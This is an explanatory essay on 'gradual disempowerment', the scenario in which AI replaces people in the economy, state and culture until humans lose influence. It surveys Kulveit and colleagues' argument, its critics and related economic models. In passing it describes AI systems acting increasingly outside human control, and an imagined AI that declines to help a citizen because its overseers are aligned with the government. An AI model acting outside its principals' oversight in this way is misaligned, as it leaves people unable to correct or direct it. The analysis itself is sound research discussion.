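# Whether AI could make human-run institutions obsolete, and why societies might keep building machines as welfare falls

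## What the question means and how institutions depend on people today

An institution is a lasting organisation or system of rules through which people act together, such as a firm, a market, a court or a state. People have staffed and directed every institution so far, and they buy what firms make, pay taxes and serve in armies. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do most of the work in institutions as well as people do, and more cheaply, institutions would need people less. Some researchers argue that production could then keep growing while human lives got worse, and that competition could keep firms and governments on this course even after they saw where it led. Critics think at least one step of the argument fails.

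Scott Alexander gave an early illustration in his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, which describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone involved has their own purpose. The inventor hopes that technology will improve the human race, the workers are supporting families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit is a means to these other purposes.

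Alexander then replaces the people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots assemble them, and a program runs the business. Each replacement makes sense for profit, so an ordinary company could make all of them without anyone wanting the end result. Next, an automated investment fund takes over the shares, and a fleet of trucks hauling raw materials between other automated companies replaces the parent as the customer. If this happens everywhere, mines, roads and factories multiply and no person benefits. Alexander doubted this last stage. The first companies have to sell to people and raise money from them, so he thought the final buyers and owners should remain human unless firms accidentally formed a loop that supplied itself (he put a question mark after the part about owners).

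### Two meanings of "obsolete"

A human-run institution could become obsolete because nobody needs it to get the work done. If robots and software make batteries more cheaply, a battery maker with a human workforce shrinks or closes. An institution could also survive but no longer affect what happens. For example, the company might keep a human board that meets every quarter and approves plans it cannot check. The board would still exist in law, but the company would make the same batteries without it.

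Today, the people who do a job and the people who direct it can be different. A landowner who lives on rents may decide what grows on the land without doing any of the farming, while a conscript does work the army needs but decides almost nothing. So showing that machines can do a job does not settle who will direct it, and the fact that a parliament still meets is weak evidence that voters control anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out the argument most fully, is concerned mainly with who directs the work. It defines a disempowered humanity as one that cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

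### Three claims that need separate evidence

The forecast of growing output and falling welfare contains three claims, which discussions often run together:

- Output can grow without people.
- People would then fare worse.
- Nobody would stop it.

Output could grow without people's help and still leave them rich. Alexander imagines governments or charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, which might then have enough spare capacity to fetch glacier water from Pluto for consumers who can't think of anything better to buy. People can also become worse off without machines being involved, as in a famine. And a society might automate, see the harm, and then tax the machines' owners or switch some machines off.

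Each of these questions needs different evidence. Whether output can grow without people depends on what machines can do, and on whether firms can find buyers once households no longer earn. How people would fare depends on who owns the machines, on the price of food, land and energy, and on how governments spend their revenue. Whether anyone would stop the process depends on how well rivals can act together when they all see a loss. A model of wages, for example, has almost no bearing on whether rivals would cooperate.

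Because the forecast requires all three claims, its probability is a product:

P(growth without people) × P(people fare worse, given that growth) × P(nobody stops it, given both)

Someone who puts each factor at 70% should put the whole forecast at about 34%. The word "given" matters because the claims are not independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power gives people influence over policy and public opinion, so people who lose their income also lose some of their ability to object. If that is right, the last factor is higher than it would be if the claims were independent.

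Two terms from economics help explain why societies might keep building machines as welfare falls. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor, as when waste from a battery plant kills the fish that a village downstream lives on. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. When every firm's dominant strategy puts costs on the other firms, all can end up worse off than if all had held back, yet even a firm that understands this has no reason to hold back alone.

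### Welfare and GDP

Welfare means how well people's lives go. The usual measures are health, lifespan, real consumption (what people's spending buys, adjusted for price changes), free time and reported satisfaction. These do not always rise and fall together. A population can live longer but have less free time, so a claim that welfare has fallen is incomplete without a stated measure.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Including only final goods avoids double counting, so the flour that a bakery uses is not added to the value of the bread. New machines count as investment, so a robot that a factory sells to an automated mine adds to GDP just as a car sold to a family does. An economy like the one in Alexander's last stage could therefore have healthy GDP growth.

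GDP can rise while welfare falls. In an invented example, a town of 100 people produces $1,000,000 of goods in a year, of which $900,000 is food, housing and other consumption and $100,000 is new machinery. Some years later, at unchanged prices, the town produces $1,300,000, with $700,000 of consumption and $600,000 of machinery. GDP has risen by 30%, but consumption per person has dropped by 22%, from $9,000 to $7,000. Unless the residents have gained in health or free time, their welfare has fallen.

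One such year proves little, because people often consume less now to have more later, as when a poor country builds its first power stations. The loss becomes lasting if the new machines only ever make more machines, or if what they make goes to somebody other than the residents.

### How wages and spending tie firms to people

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to explain the present arrangement. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, maintain a system that reliably supplies coffee to a customer none of them has to care about. The customer can pay mainly because she is also paid for her work. Firms pay wages, people spend them, and that spending guides what firms produce, since firms that make what nobody buys go under. This gives firms a reason to serve people, which the paper calls implicit alignment. People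 also apply deliberate pressure through votes, boycotts and strikes, which the paper calls explicit alignment.

Two ratios roughly indicate the size of this circuit in the United States. Writers commonly put consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and labour's share of income at about 60%, and Kulveit and colleagues use both figures. The consumption figure is still nearly right, but the labour figure needs qualification.

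Consumer spending made up 67.9% of GDP in 2024, the last year in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), a series of official data that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. The share has stayed between 66.6% and 68.6% in every year since 2001. Over a longer span it has moved a good deal more:

| Year | Consumer spending as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 81.8% |
| 1944 | 48.4% |
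| 1967 | 58.9% |
| 2024 | 67.9% |

The 1932 figure comes from the depth of the Great Depression, when investment had collapsed, so a high share does not mean that consumers are doing well. In 1943 and 1944, while the federal government was buying for a war, households accounted for less than half of spending. The economy kept producing for the government, which still depended on people to work in the factories and to fight. Households can therefore stop being the main buyers without becoming dispensable.

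Consumer spending still contributed to growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with investment and government spending. Real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth rose from 2.2% in the previous quarter mainly because of investment and government spending.

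### The labour share and the dispute over measuring it

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed close to 60% of US GDP for over a century, a regularity that the economist Nicholas Kaldor included among his "stylized facts" about growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a lower official figure of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the quarterly series began in 1947.

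The seven-point gap between the two numbers can't be read as a fall, because the official figure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. The official figure leaves out government, where pay makes up most of measured output, and owner-occupied housing, which generates measured income with hardly any labour. The first omission lowers the measured labour share and the second raises it. The record low is better evidence against a constant labour share, because it is measured against the series' own past.

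Small changes in the series mean little. The August issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.9%, and in September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered that to 52.8%. Both were record lows when they appeared. In November the agency called a preliminary figure of 53.0% the lowest on record, which can only be true if the 30 September revision of the national accounts had raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0%.

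A deeper difficulty is that no record separates what self-employed people earn from their labour from what they earn on their capital, such as a plumber's van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that proprietors earn the same per hour for their labour as employees in the same sector. Suppose that employees average $40 an hour and a plumber makes $150,000 from 2,000 hours of work. The rule assigns $80,000 to labour and $70,000 to capital, even if almost all of the $150,000 is a reward for her skill. A shopkeeper who works the same hours and makes only $50,000 is also assigned $80,000 in wages, which leaves a negative return on his shop. The rule can therefore understate or overstate the labour share. It distorts the trend only to the extent that self-employment, or what the self-employed earn relative to employees, changes over time.

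Other figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics do not support reading the record low as a sign that machines are already pushing people out of production. The labour share equals unit labour cost (the pay that goes into one unit of output) divided by the price of that unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labour costs. In the August estimates for the second quarter, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% and output prices at 7.0%, which lowers the share even if no worker loses a job. Over the year to the third quarter, the Bureau reported in November, the labour share fell, but hours worked rose by 0.2% and real hourly pay by 1.0%, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

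The 53% labour share measures what people receive for their work, not how much of production depends on them. If every employee stayed at home, far more than 53% of output would stop. What people receive also depends on their bargaining power and how scarce their skills are, as well as on whether firms could manage without them. Households also pay for some of their consumption with pensions, dividends and state benefits, so they could lose some wage income and keep spending if they had enough of these.

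### How taxes and service tie states to people

States depend on people to fund them and to carry out their decisions. Governments tax wages and much of what people spend them on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour brings in income tax and social security contributions, whereas AI systems carry few equivalent charges. When workers fall ill, emigrate or lose their jobs, the government collects less and may have to pay out more. Governments also rely on clerks to process their decisions and on police and soldiers to enforce them. If too many of these people refuse to obey, the government cannot carry out its orders.

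This dependence may protect people less than it seems to. It gives employers and rulers a reason to keep people able and willing enough to do their part, but slave plantations did that with violence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that markets have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant, and claim only that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Institutions also support many people who do little or no paid work, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Pensioners buy things and vote, and people with severe disabilities have relatives and legal rights, so economic usefulness cannot be the only reason institutions serve people. It is harder to say how much of people's present welfare depends on their economic usefulness, because no society has yet had an economy that could do without most of its people.

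## The argument that capable AI would remove that dependence

The fear that machines might supplant people is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler treated machines as a form of life that people breed by keeping the best designs, and he predicted that machines would one day stand to humans as humans stand to horses and dogs. He did not expect this to be unpleasant. People treat their livestock fairly well because they depend on it, he reasoned, and machines would treat people well for the same reason, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. (He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.)

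That reassurance fails if machines can supply, repair and build themselves. In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander described a fully automated economy where they do, which he called an "ascended economy". He saw the DAO, an investment fund that had no managers and allocated money by its members' votes, as an early and primitive step towards it.

Alexander expected ascended companies to be hard to regulate. If a government banned Uber, somebody could write a ride-sharing program that took payment in Bitcoin and bought its own computing power out of the fares, and the police would find no company to close. He also worried about long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer serves the next one slightly badly, the mine's output may have little to do with what anybody wants. But he did not predict this future, because he expected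 a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) to upset everything before such an economy could develop.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues turned this kind of story into an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came out in January 2025. At the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented it as an existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or of permanently losing control of the future. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, with no sudden seizure of power. The argument consists of six claims:

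1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
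4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse.
6. If several systems drift at once, people would probably end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they could not secure food and shelter.

The claim about deliberate and unintended influence restates the distinction between explicit and implicit alignment. The claim about declining reliance on people is more important to the argument, because it makes explicit alignment depend partly on implicit alignment. A government that ignores an election result today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders. If it could manage without workers, taxpayers and soldiers, it would risk less by ignoring the result.

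The claim about bad rewards does not depend on job losses. For example, a betting company already profits from customers who cannot stop gambling. Software that identifies those customers sooner and finds the right moment to offer them a free bet would increase the profit and the harm, even if the company kept its whole staff.

These claims could all be true even if every AI system followed its instructions. A firm could tell its software to raise profits, a ministry could tell its software to cut costs, and people could lose influence as a side effect. Most work on AI risk instead concerns systems that seize power and are misaligned, meaning they don't do what their developer or user wants.

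The wording gets stronger as the argument proceeds. Systems "might" drift if they rely less on people, but drift in several systems would "likely" end in disempowerment. For drift to lead to disempowerment, it has to be large, continue, and happen in several systems together. In support, Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms that could push the systems in the same direction, but they do not estimate how strong those mechanisms are.

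### What AI would replace in the economy, the state and culture

Firms need people to work, make decisions and buy what they produce. Earlier machines mostly replaced particular skills, so a weaver displaced by a power loom could look for another kind of job. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because a system that matches people at most kinds of mental work could take those other jobs too. Firms would then have no commercial reason to pay people or to care whether they were healthy and educated, and households with less pay would have less influence over what firms produce. Employees could also no longer restrain firms by objecting to orders or resigning over them. Much depends on how completely AI replaces people. If it took over office work but not physical work, nurses and electricians could still bring a country to a halt by striking.

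States need money, officials, soldiers and most people's obedience. With capable AI, a government could fund itself by taxing automated firms, use software to decide claims and permits, and keep order with automated surveillance and weapons. A tax strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten it. Politicians might also ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing the laws very much.

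Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the conclusion but not every part of this mechanism. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he doubts that taxation matters much to representation, recalling Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel physically. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and productive and avoid provoking a revolt, and he expects AI to remove both constraints.

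Culture means the ideas, customs, stories and art that people pass on. It needs people to create it, repeat it and live by it, which limits how harmful it can become. A community whose customs leave it unable to feed itself dies out or loses its members. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, mostly criticises the argument, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls this a great point. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive to survive. Once machines do the work, a custom could spread even if it left the people who adopted it worse off. AI could also write the songs, present the news and keep people company, so people would pick up more of their ideas from machines instead of each other.

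Davidson still expects culture to serve people as long as they have much more money than AI systems do, because producers will make what paying customers like. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers like. As an example, he cited anonymous social media accounts that some people in India and Pakistan run for the small sums their posts earn. He thinks these accounts influence the opinions of much richer Americans. However, the accounts make money only if Americans choose to read them, which weakens the example. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a small budget might be enough to make content about as engaging as it can get. If so, people could fund 1% of what AI produces, and readers who preferred that 1% could choose it.

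### Four pressures to adopt AI

People might foresee this and decide to keep humans in these roles. Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would make it difficult to do so.

Competition is one reason institutions might hand decisions to AI. A firm that requires human approval for every decision is slower and has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so it loses customers. States face a similar problem with armies and intelligence services.

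Another is scalability. Training a tax lawyer takes years, and nobody can copy a good one. A firm with one good program can run a thousand copies if it has enough computers, and can update them all overnight. AI could therefore spread through an occupation much faster than a new method spreads among people, who each have to learn it.

Governance gaps arise because new systems appear faster than regulators can write rules for them. By the time a rule on automated lending takes effect, banks may have reorganised around software regulators did not anticipate, and removing that software would be expensive.

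The last pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, can start before AI is able to do the job. If students expect software to read medical scans within ten years, fewer will spend ten years learning to read them, and hospitals will hesitate to pay for their training. The resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the software. Mistaken expectations could start this cycle too. But a shortage of radiologists also raises their pay, which draws some students back. How far the cycle goes depends on how strongly higher pay offsets the fear of being replaced.

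### How trouble would spread between the systems

Suppose a government responds to job losses by taxing AI use. Firms that profit from AI have a reason to oppose the tax, and the more they automate, the more they can spend on lobbying and on advertising that presents automation as progress. If they succeed, the tax stays low, automation continues, and they have more to spend next time. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to shape policy and public opinion in this way, and cultural changes to affect what people buy and how they vote. A state with advanced AI could also influence culture directly and make it harder for its opponents to organise.

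Davidson raised a good objection to this part of the argument. Links between the three systems can make a change larger, but they don't determine its direction. Since the systems start out serving people fairly well, the links could just as easily keep them that way. For example, voters who still have power could tax automated firms, and the revenue would keep households spending. Those households would also have money to support media and parties that defend their interests.

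David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, answered that the most worrying change is the spread of the belief that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition might spread such a belief. He thought the danger would then be competitive pressure to hand control to AI systems that are not trustworthy enough, and that this would depend little on how the economy, state and culture affect one another. If he is right, the four pressures matter more than the links between those three.

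### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, while in absolute disempowerment they can no longer secure basic needs. The gap between the two can be wide. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while the share that goes to people falls from 100% to 5%. People would have five times as much as before, and owners or machines with other purposes would control the remaining 95%. By the usual measures of welfare this would be an improvement, at least until those owners or machines start to bid for the land and energy that people use.

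Kulveit and colleagues compare absolute disempowerment to the condition of cattle on an industrial farm, which have no part in the decisions that govern their lives. This comparison, a grimmer version of Butler's livestock, fits the loss of control better than the loss of usefulness, because cattle are useful to the farmer, who raises them for sale.

The distinction matters for judging the critics. Several of them accept that most people might lose influence, and reject only the prediction that all of humanity would lose it or that people would go hungry.

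### How much depends on institutions needing people

The argument assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need people. If so, removing that need would remove most of people's protection. But the need may be only one cause among several, including elections, courts, habit, and the fact that officials and executives are themselves people with families. Losing it would then do damage, but the other protections might hold.

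Pensioners are weaker evidence for these other causes than they seem. A pensioner votes in an electorate full of workers, and her children may be among them. The state might stop paying her pension if nobody in the electorate were useful to it.

The argument also requires that a government's need for its people still helps sustain their rights now. A government might give ordinary men the vote because it needs them as soldiers, and fifty years later need far fewer soldiers. By then, repealing the vote would be dangerous for any politician who tried it, and most people would think it wrong. The right would no longer depend on the need that led to it.

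Kulveit replies that formal rights can outlast the power behind them. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Others in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The example supports Kulveit on one point, since the crown has kept its ceremonies and titles for centuries without the power. But it gives no reason to think that people would fail to notice they were losing power, or would give it up without a fight.

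Testing the assumption directly would require states that no longer needed most of their people. States that depend on oil revenue come closest, but even they employ many of their citizens.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment could become an existential threat if individual AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. Before reorganising a company or a ministry, the people in charge could ask an AI what would happen. If it predicted that they would all lose control, they would choose a different structure. Shareholders, board members and politicians generally want to keep their power, and Greenblatt expects that wish to be enough, even if they have little public spirit.

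In one reply to him, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an adviser who follows people's preferences cannot give them wisdom they don't want. Hugo Chávez, for example, could have asked any economist in the world about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have warned him against them. Byrnes also recalled that American officials prohibited some COVID testing early in the pandemic. He thought that in such cases junior officials ask what the standard procedure is and senior ones ask what would embarrass them least, so nobody asks an adviser whether the rule makes sense. Byrnes also set out the optimistic case and did not decide between the two.

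David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, conceded that alignment with designers' intentions might be sufficient. He thought the answer depends mainly on how hard it is for rivals to coordinate. Good advice could save them if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

Kulveit questioned who would be asking for the advice. He argued that firms and governments will develop and deploy most AI and align it with their own interests, which match people's interests less closely than they appear to. Chief executives and prime ministers have some freedom, but they spend much of their time doing what the organisation requires of anyone in their job. He imagined a citizen who asks an AI how to preserve human influence. The AI answers that it would take a massive reform of government, then declines to help further because government-aligned overseers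 supervise it.

Greenblatt's argument works best against harms that nobody foresees, since an AI could point them out. It is weaker when everyone foresees the harm but stopping alone would put anyone at too great a disadvantage. He also responds to that problem by arguing that the people who own AI could keep their power without coordinating.

### Whether the people who own AI would keep control

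Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the best-known statement of this objection. He thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. If AI does what its owners want, its owners are still in charge. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about investment. People own nearly all capital now, and each of them could have an AI that invests as skilfully as any other AI. People who save should then keep roughly the share of wealth they started with, however fast the economy grows.

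Krueger replied with a thought experiment. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the humans must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that the extra condition slows team B down, so team A survives, but its humans are no longer in power.

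Greenblatt questioned why only one team should survive and how much the condition would handicap team B. An aligned AI could pursue power for team B exactly as team A's AI does, and let the humans decide later what to do with the resources. If alignment is solved, the condition barely handicaps team B, which wins about half the time.

He then worked through a case in which alignment is not solved. Suppose that team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month making its AI trustworthy. It now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the probability that team B wins with its humans in control is

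2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This loss is serious, a third of the original 1/2. But Greenblatt regards it as a one-time loss caused by misaligned AI, whereas gradual disempowerment would require team B to keep falling behind.

Krueger and Greenblatt disagree mainly about whether keeping humans in charge would reduce a group's resources once or keep slowing its growth. The difference matters because growth compounds. If two teams start with equal resources and team B gives up a tenth of its resources once, then grows as fast as team A, it will always have 90% as much as team A. If team B instead grows by 8% a year while team A grows by 10%, it will have about 40% as much after 50 years and 16% after a century. Krueger expects a lasting disadvantage even if alignment succeeds, because checking that an AI deserves trust would still take substantial resources and less careful rivals would skip the check.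 Greenblatt expects trustworthy AI to take over most of the checking. Neither has evidence from systems capable enough to settle the question.

Mowshowitz disputes the premise that AI would stay under its owners' control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he adds a seventh assumption to the six claims, that AI systems will increasingly act without direct human control because owners who allow this get better results. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked when humans were ever in control, and expected rival AI systems to check one another. Mowshowitz replied that human preferences have collectively shaped events even though nobody was in charge, and that AI systems could keep each other in check without protecting anyone else.

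Ownership also depends on institutions. Kulveit noted that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Duvenaud added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People who live entirely on capital would be in the pensioner's position, so they would need the state's protection more than workers do now.

Kulveit told critics that a government's AI could be aligned with the state as an organisation or with particular people, such as the president. In the first case, officials would gradually be reduced to approving the AI's decisions. In the second, a republic would become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's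 two options also leave out an AI that answers to a legislature, a court, or several bodies that can block one another.

Most of this debate is about whether some humans would keep power, and a typical person could lose out either way. Greenblatt thinks all humans might soon be out of work, and that a typical person should not find his view reassuring. The disagreement matters more for choosing remedies. If the main danger is a small group using AI to take over, the remedies include limiting who can command government AI and guarding against secret loyalties in it. If nobody stays in control, restraining particular people will not help much. Duvenaud granted that he and his colleagues should perhaps have described human power grabs, but thought that in a slow process they become hard to tell from ordinary growth. He asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

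### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson also thinks that people could watch the process happen and respond to it, but the word "gradual" may suggest more time than they would have. Mowshowitz cites a summary by the writer Benjamin Todd in which the process could take 5 to 10 years, and expects people to lose the ability to recover before it ends. A country that takes several years to pass and implement a major law might have time for one or two attempts. The time available also depends on how quickly people lose the ability to act, since a strike could succeed in the third year but fail in the eighth.

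Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the most detailed criticism on this point. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that usually redirect a technology. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both contain feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. People in these scenarios watch passively as their society heads towards catastrophe. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

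Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could change the outcome. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Shared beliefs can produce organised movements. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did. He also describes reactance, a psychological reaction in which people who feel they are losing a freedom try to win it back.

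Together, these reactions could change the course of AI before it becomes capable enough to make people dispensable. Jedlička calls such a change a social singularity, after the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress abruptly transforms society. The social singularity would instead result from people anticipating that point. Predicting disempowerment could even provoke enough resistance to prevent it.

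Jedlička is right that the scenario needs a better account of opposition, but his claim that it contains no restraining feedback goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might use the state and culture to protect their economic position, and argue that economic pressure would wear this down. They don't explain when resistance would win, and neither does Jedlička. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and he leaves it to later research to determine when each mechanism becomes decisive.

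His examples also partly fit the argument he is criticising. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked as much, the strike would have put much less pressure on the studios. Such resistance is therefore most promising early on, while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Movements that rely on votes or public sympathy could stay strong for longer, provided that votes and sympathy do not themselves depend on people's usefulness.

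Jedlička also argues that countries will take different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how firms deploy AI. He therefore thinks "global and permanent" disempowerment is less likely than a patchwork in which some societies restrain AI and others do not. Human-run institutions would then survive in some places, and people elsewhere could copy them. The patchwork could last only if the countries that automated fastest did not outcompete the rest in trade or threaten them militarily, and Jedlička himself expects AI arms races that might lead to international confrontation.

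## Whether production can grow without human buyers, and who would own it

The usual objection to an economy without workers is that people who earn nothing can't buy its output. The behavioural economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, found this argument in books by Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. Ford reasoned that in a mass market, wage earners are also the people who buy the products, so an economy that stops paying wages must eventually decline.

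Firms, as well as households, buy what the economy produces. Every sale is income for someone, who can spend it on machines instead of consumer goods. Whether output falls therefore depends on what the owners of automated firms do with their money.

### An economy that reinvests everything

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, John von Neumann (1945) worked out how an economy can grow by using goods to make other goods. Each process in the model takes in certain quantities of goods and produces other quantities one period later. The output of one process can be the input of another, so steel can be used to make robots, which then produce more steel.

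Von Neumann looked for a state in which the whole economy expands in fixed proportions, with every quantity growing by the same factor α each period. Two conditions have to hold:

- For each good, α × (the amount that all processes use) ≤ the amount that they produce.
- For each process, β × (the cost of what it uses) ≥ the value of what it produces.

Here β is the interest factor, which is 1.2 when the interest rate is 20%. The first condition means that the economy cannot use goods that it has not made. The second means that no process earns more than the going rate of interest. Goods in surplus are free, and nobody runs a process at a loss. He proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β in every solution, so an economy that reinvests everything grows at its own rate of interest. (The common value can be below 1, in which case the economy shrinks.)

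People appear in von Neumann's model only as workers, and their food and housing count as inputs to production. He assumed that all income above these necessities goes back into production, and that natural resources and labour can expand without limit. If machines replace the workers, food and housing are no longer inputs. The model then describes an economy in which machine-run firms trade only with one another and no output goes to people.

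In an invented economy with only robots and steel, 100 robots each mine 3 tonnes of steel in the first year. Building a robot takes 10 tonnes, so the 300 tonnes make 30 new ones. Ten old robots wear out, so the next year starts with 120. The stock grows by 20% a year. The interest rate is also 20%, because a robot built from 10 tonnes of steel mines 3 tonnes a year, and 2 tonnes remain after making up for wear.

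Now suppose that people take 100 of the 300 tonnes for themselves. The other 200 tonnes make 20 robots, 10 wear out, and the stock grows by 10%. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the general formula:

growth rate = sA − d

In this formula, s is the share of output that goes into new robots, A is the number of robots that one robot can build in a year, and d is the share of robots that wears out each year. With A at 0.3 and d at 0.1, growth is 20% when s is 1 and 10% when s is two thirds. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption*, Michio Morishima added this kind of consumption to von Neumann's model in 1960 by including wages and letting owners spend part of their profits. In the robot example, people spend half of the yearly profit of 200 tonnes, so the economy grows at half the rate of interest.

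Over a longer period it matters a great deal whether people keep taking the same 100 tonnes or take more as the economy grows.

| What people take each year | Robots after 10 years | Robots after 20 years | What people then receive in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 619 | 3,834 | 0 |
| 100 tonnes | 360 | 1,967 | 100 tonnes |
| 1 tonne per robot | 259 | 673 | 673 tonnes |

If people get a fixed 100 tonnes, they are no poorer after 20 years, but their share of output falls from a third to less than 2%. If they get one tonne per robot, they keep their third and become much richer, but the economy is only about a third as large as it would otherwise have been. If the two economies competed for the same ore, the one that gave people less would soon have more robots to mine it.

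Growth like this cannot continue forever, because a stock that grows by 20% a year increases a thousandfold in 38 years and eventually runs short of ore, energy or land. It is hard to say how soon this would happen. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that copying much faster than 20% a year is physically possible, although octopuses multiply that fast only while they have enough food and space.

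### Whether anybody would want such an economy

The robot example shows that machine firms could be one another's customers, but it doesn't explain why anyone would set them up that way. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined almost the same pair of companies, which could eventually fill the universe with steel and robots. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product instead of money if the price is low enough.

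Alexander expected such a loop to form only by accident. A rich person could finance one but would have no reason to, because it would serve nobody. His example was two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. That accident involved only a price, whereas a loop of mines and factories would need land, energy and legal title, and the people who controlled these would have many chances to notice it.

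His doubt makes most sense if owners invest only to consume later. But owners who have everything they want and see no customers for a new factory might not invest. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is cheaper. When machines take over the groves too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most machines stand idle.

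He then puts numbers on a larger economy. Output equals a baseline amount of consumption divided by the fraction of each extra dollar that people do not spend. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average people spend 62 cents and keep 38, and with baseline consumption of 38 that gives

38 ÷ 0.38 = 100

After AI arrives, labour's share of income drops to 5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. The average dollar now leads to 23.5 cents of spending, and output is

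40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52

The economy shrinks by 48% although it could produce far more than before.

The result depends heavily on baseline consumption. With these numbers, output starts to fall once labour's share drops below about 57%. If cheaper goods doubled baseline consumption, output would stay at 100 even with labour's share at 5%. The official US labour share reached a record low in 2026 while GDP was growing, so something this version of the model omits must be making up for weaker spending out of wages.

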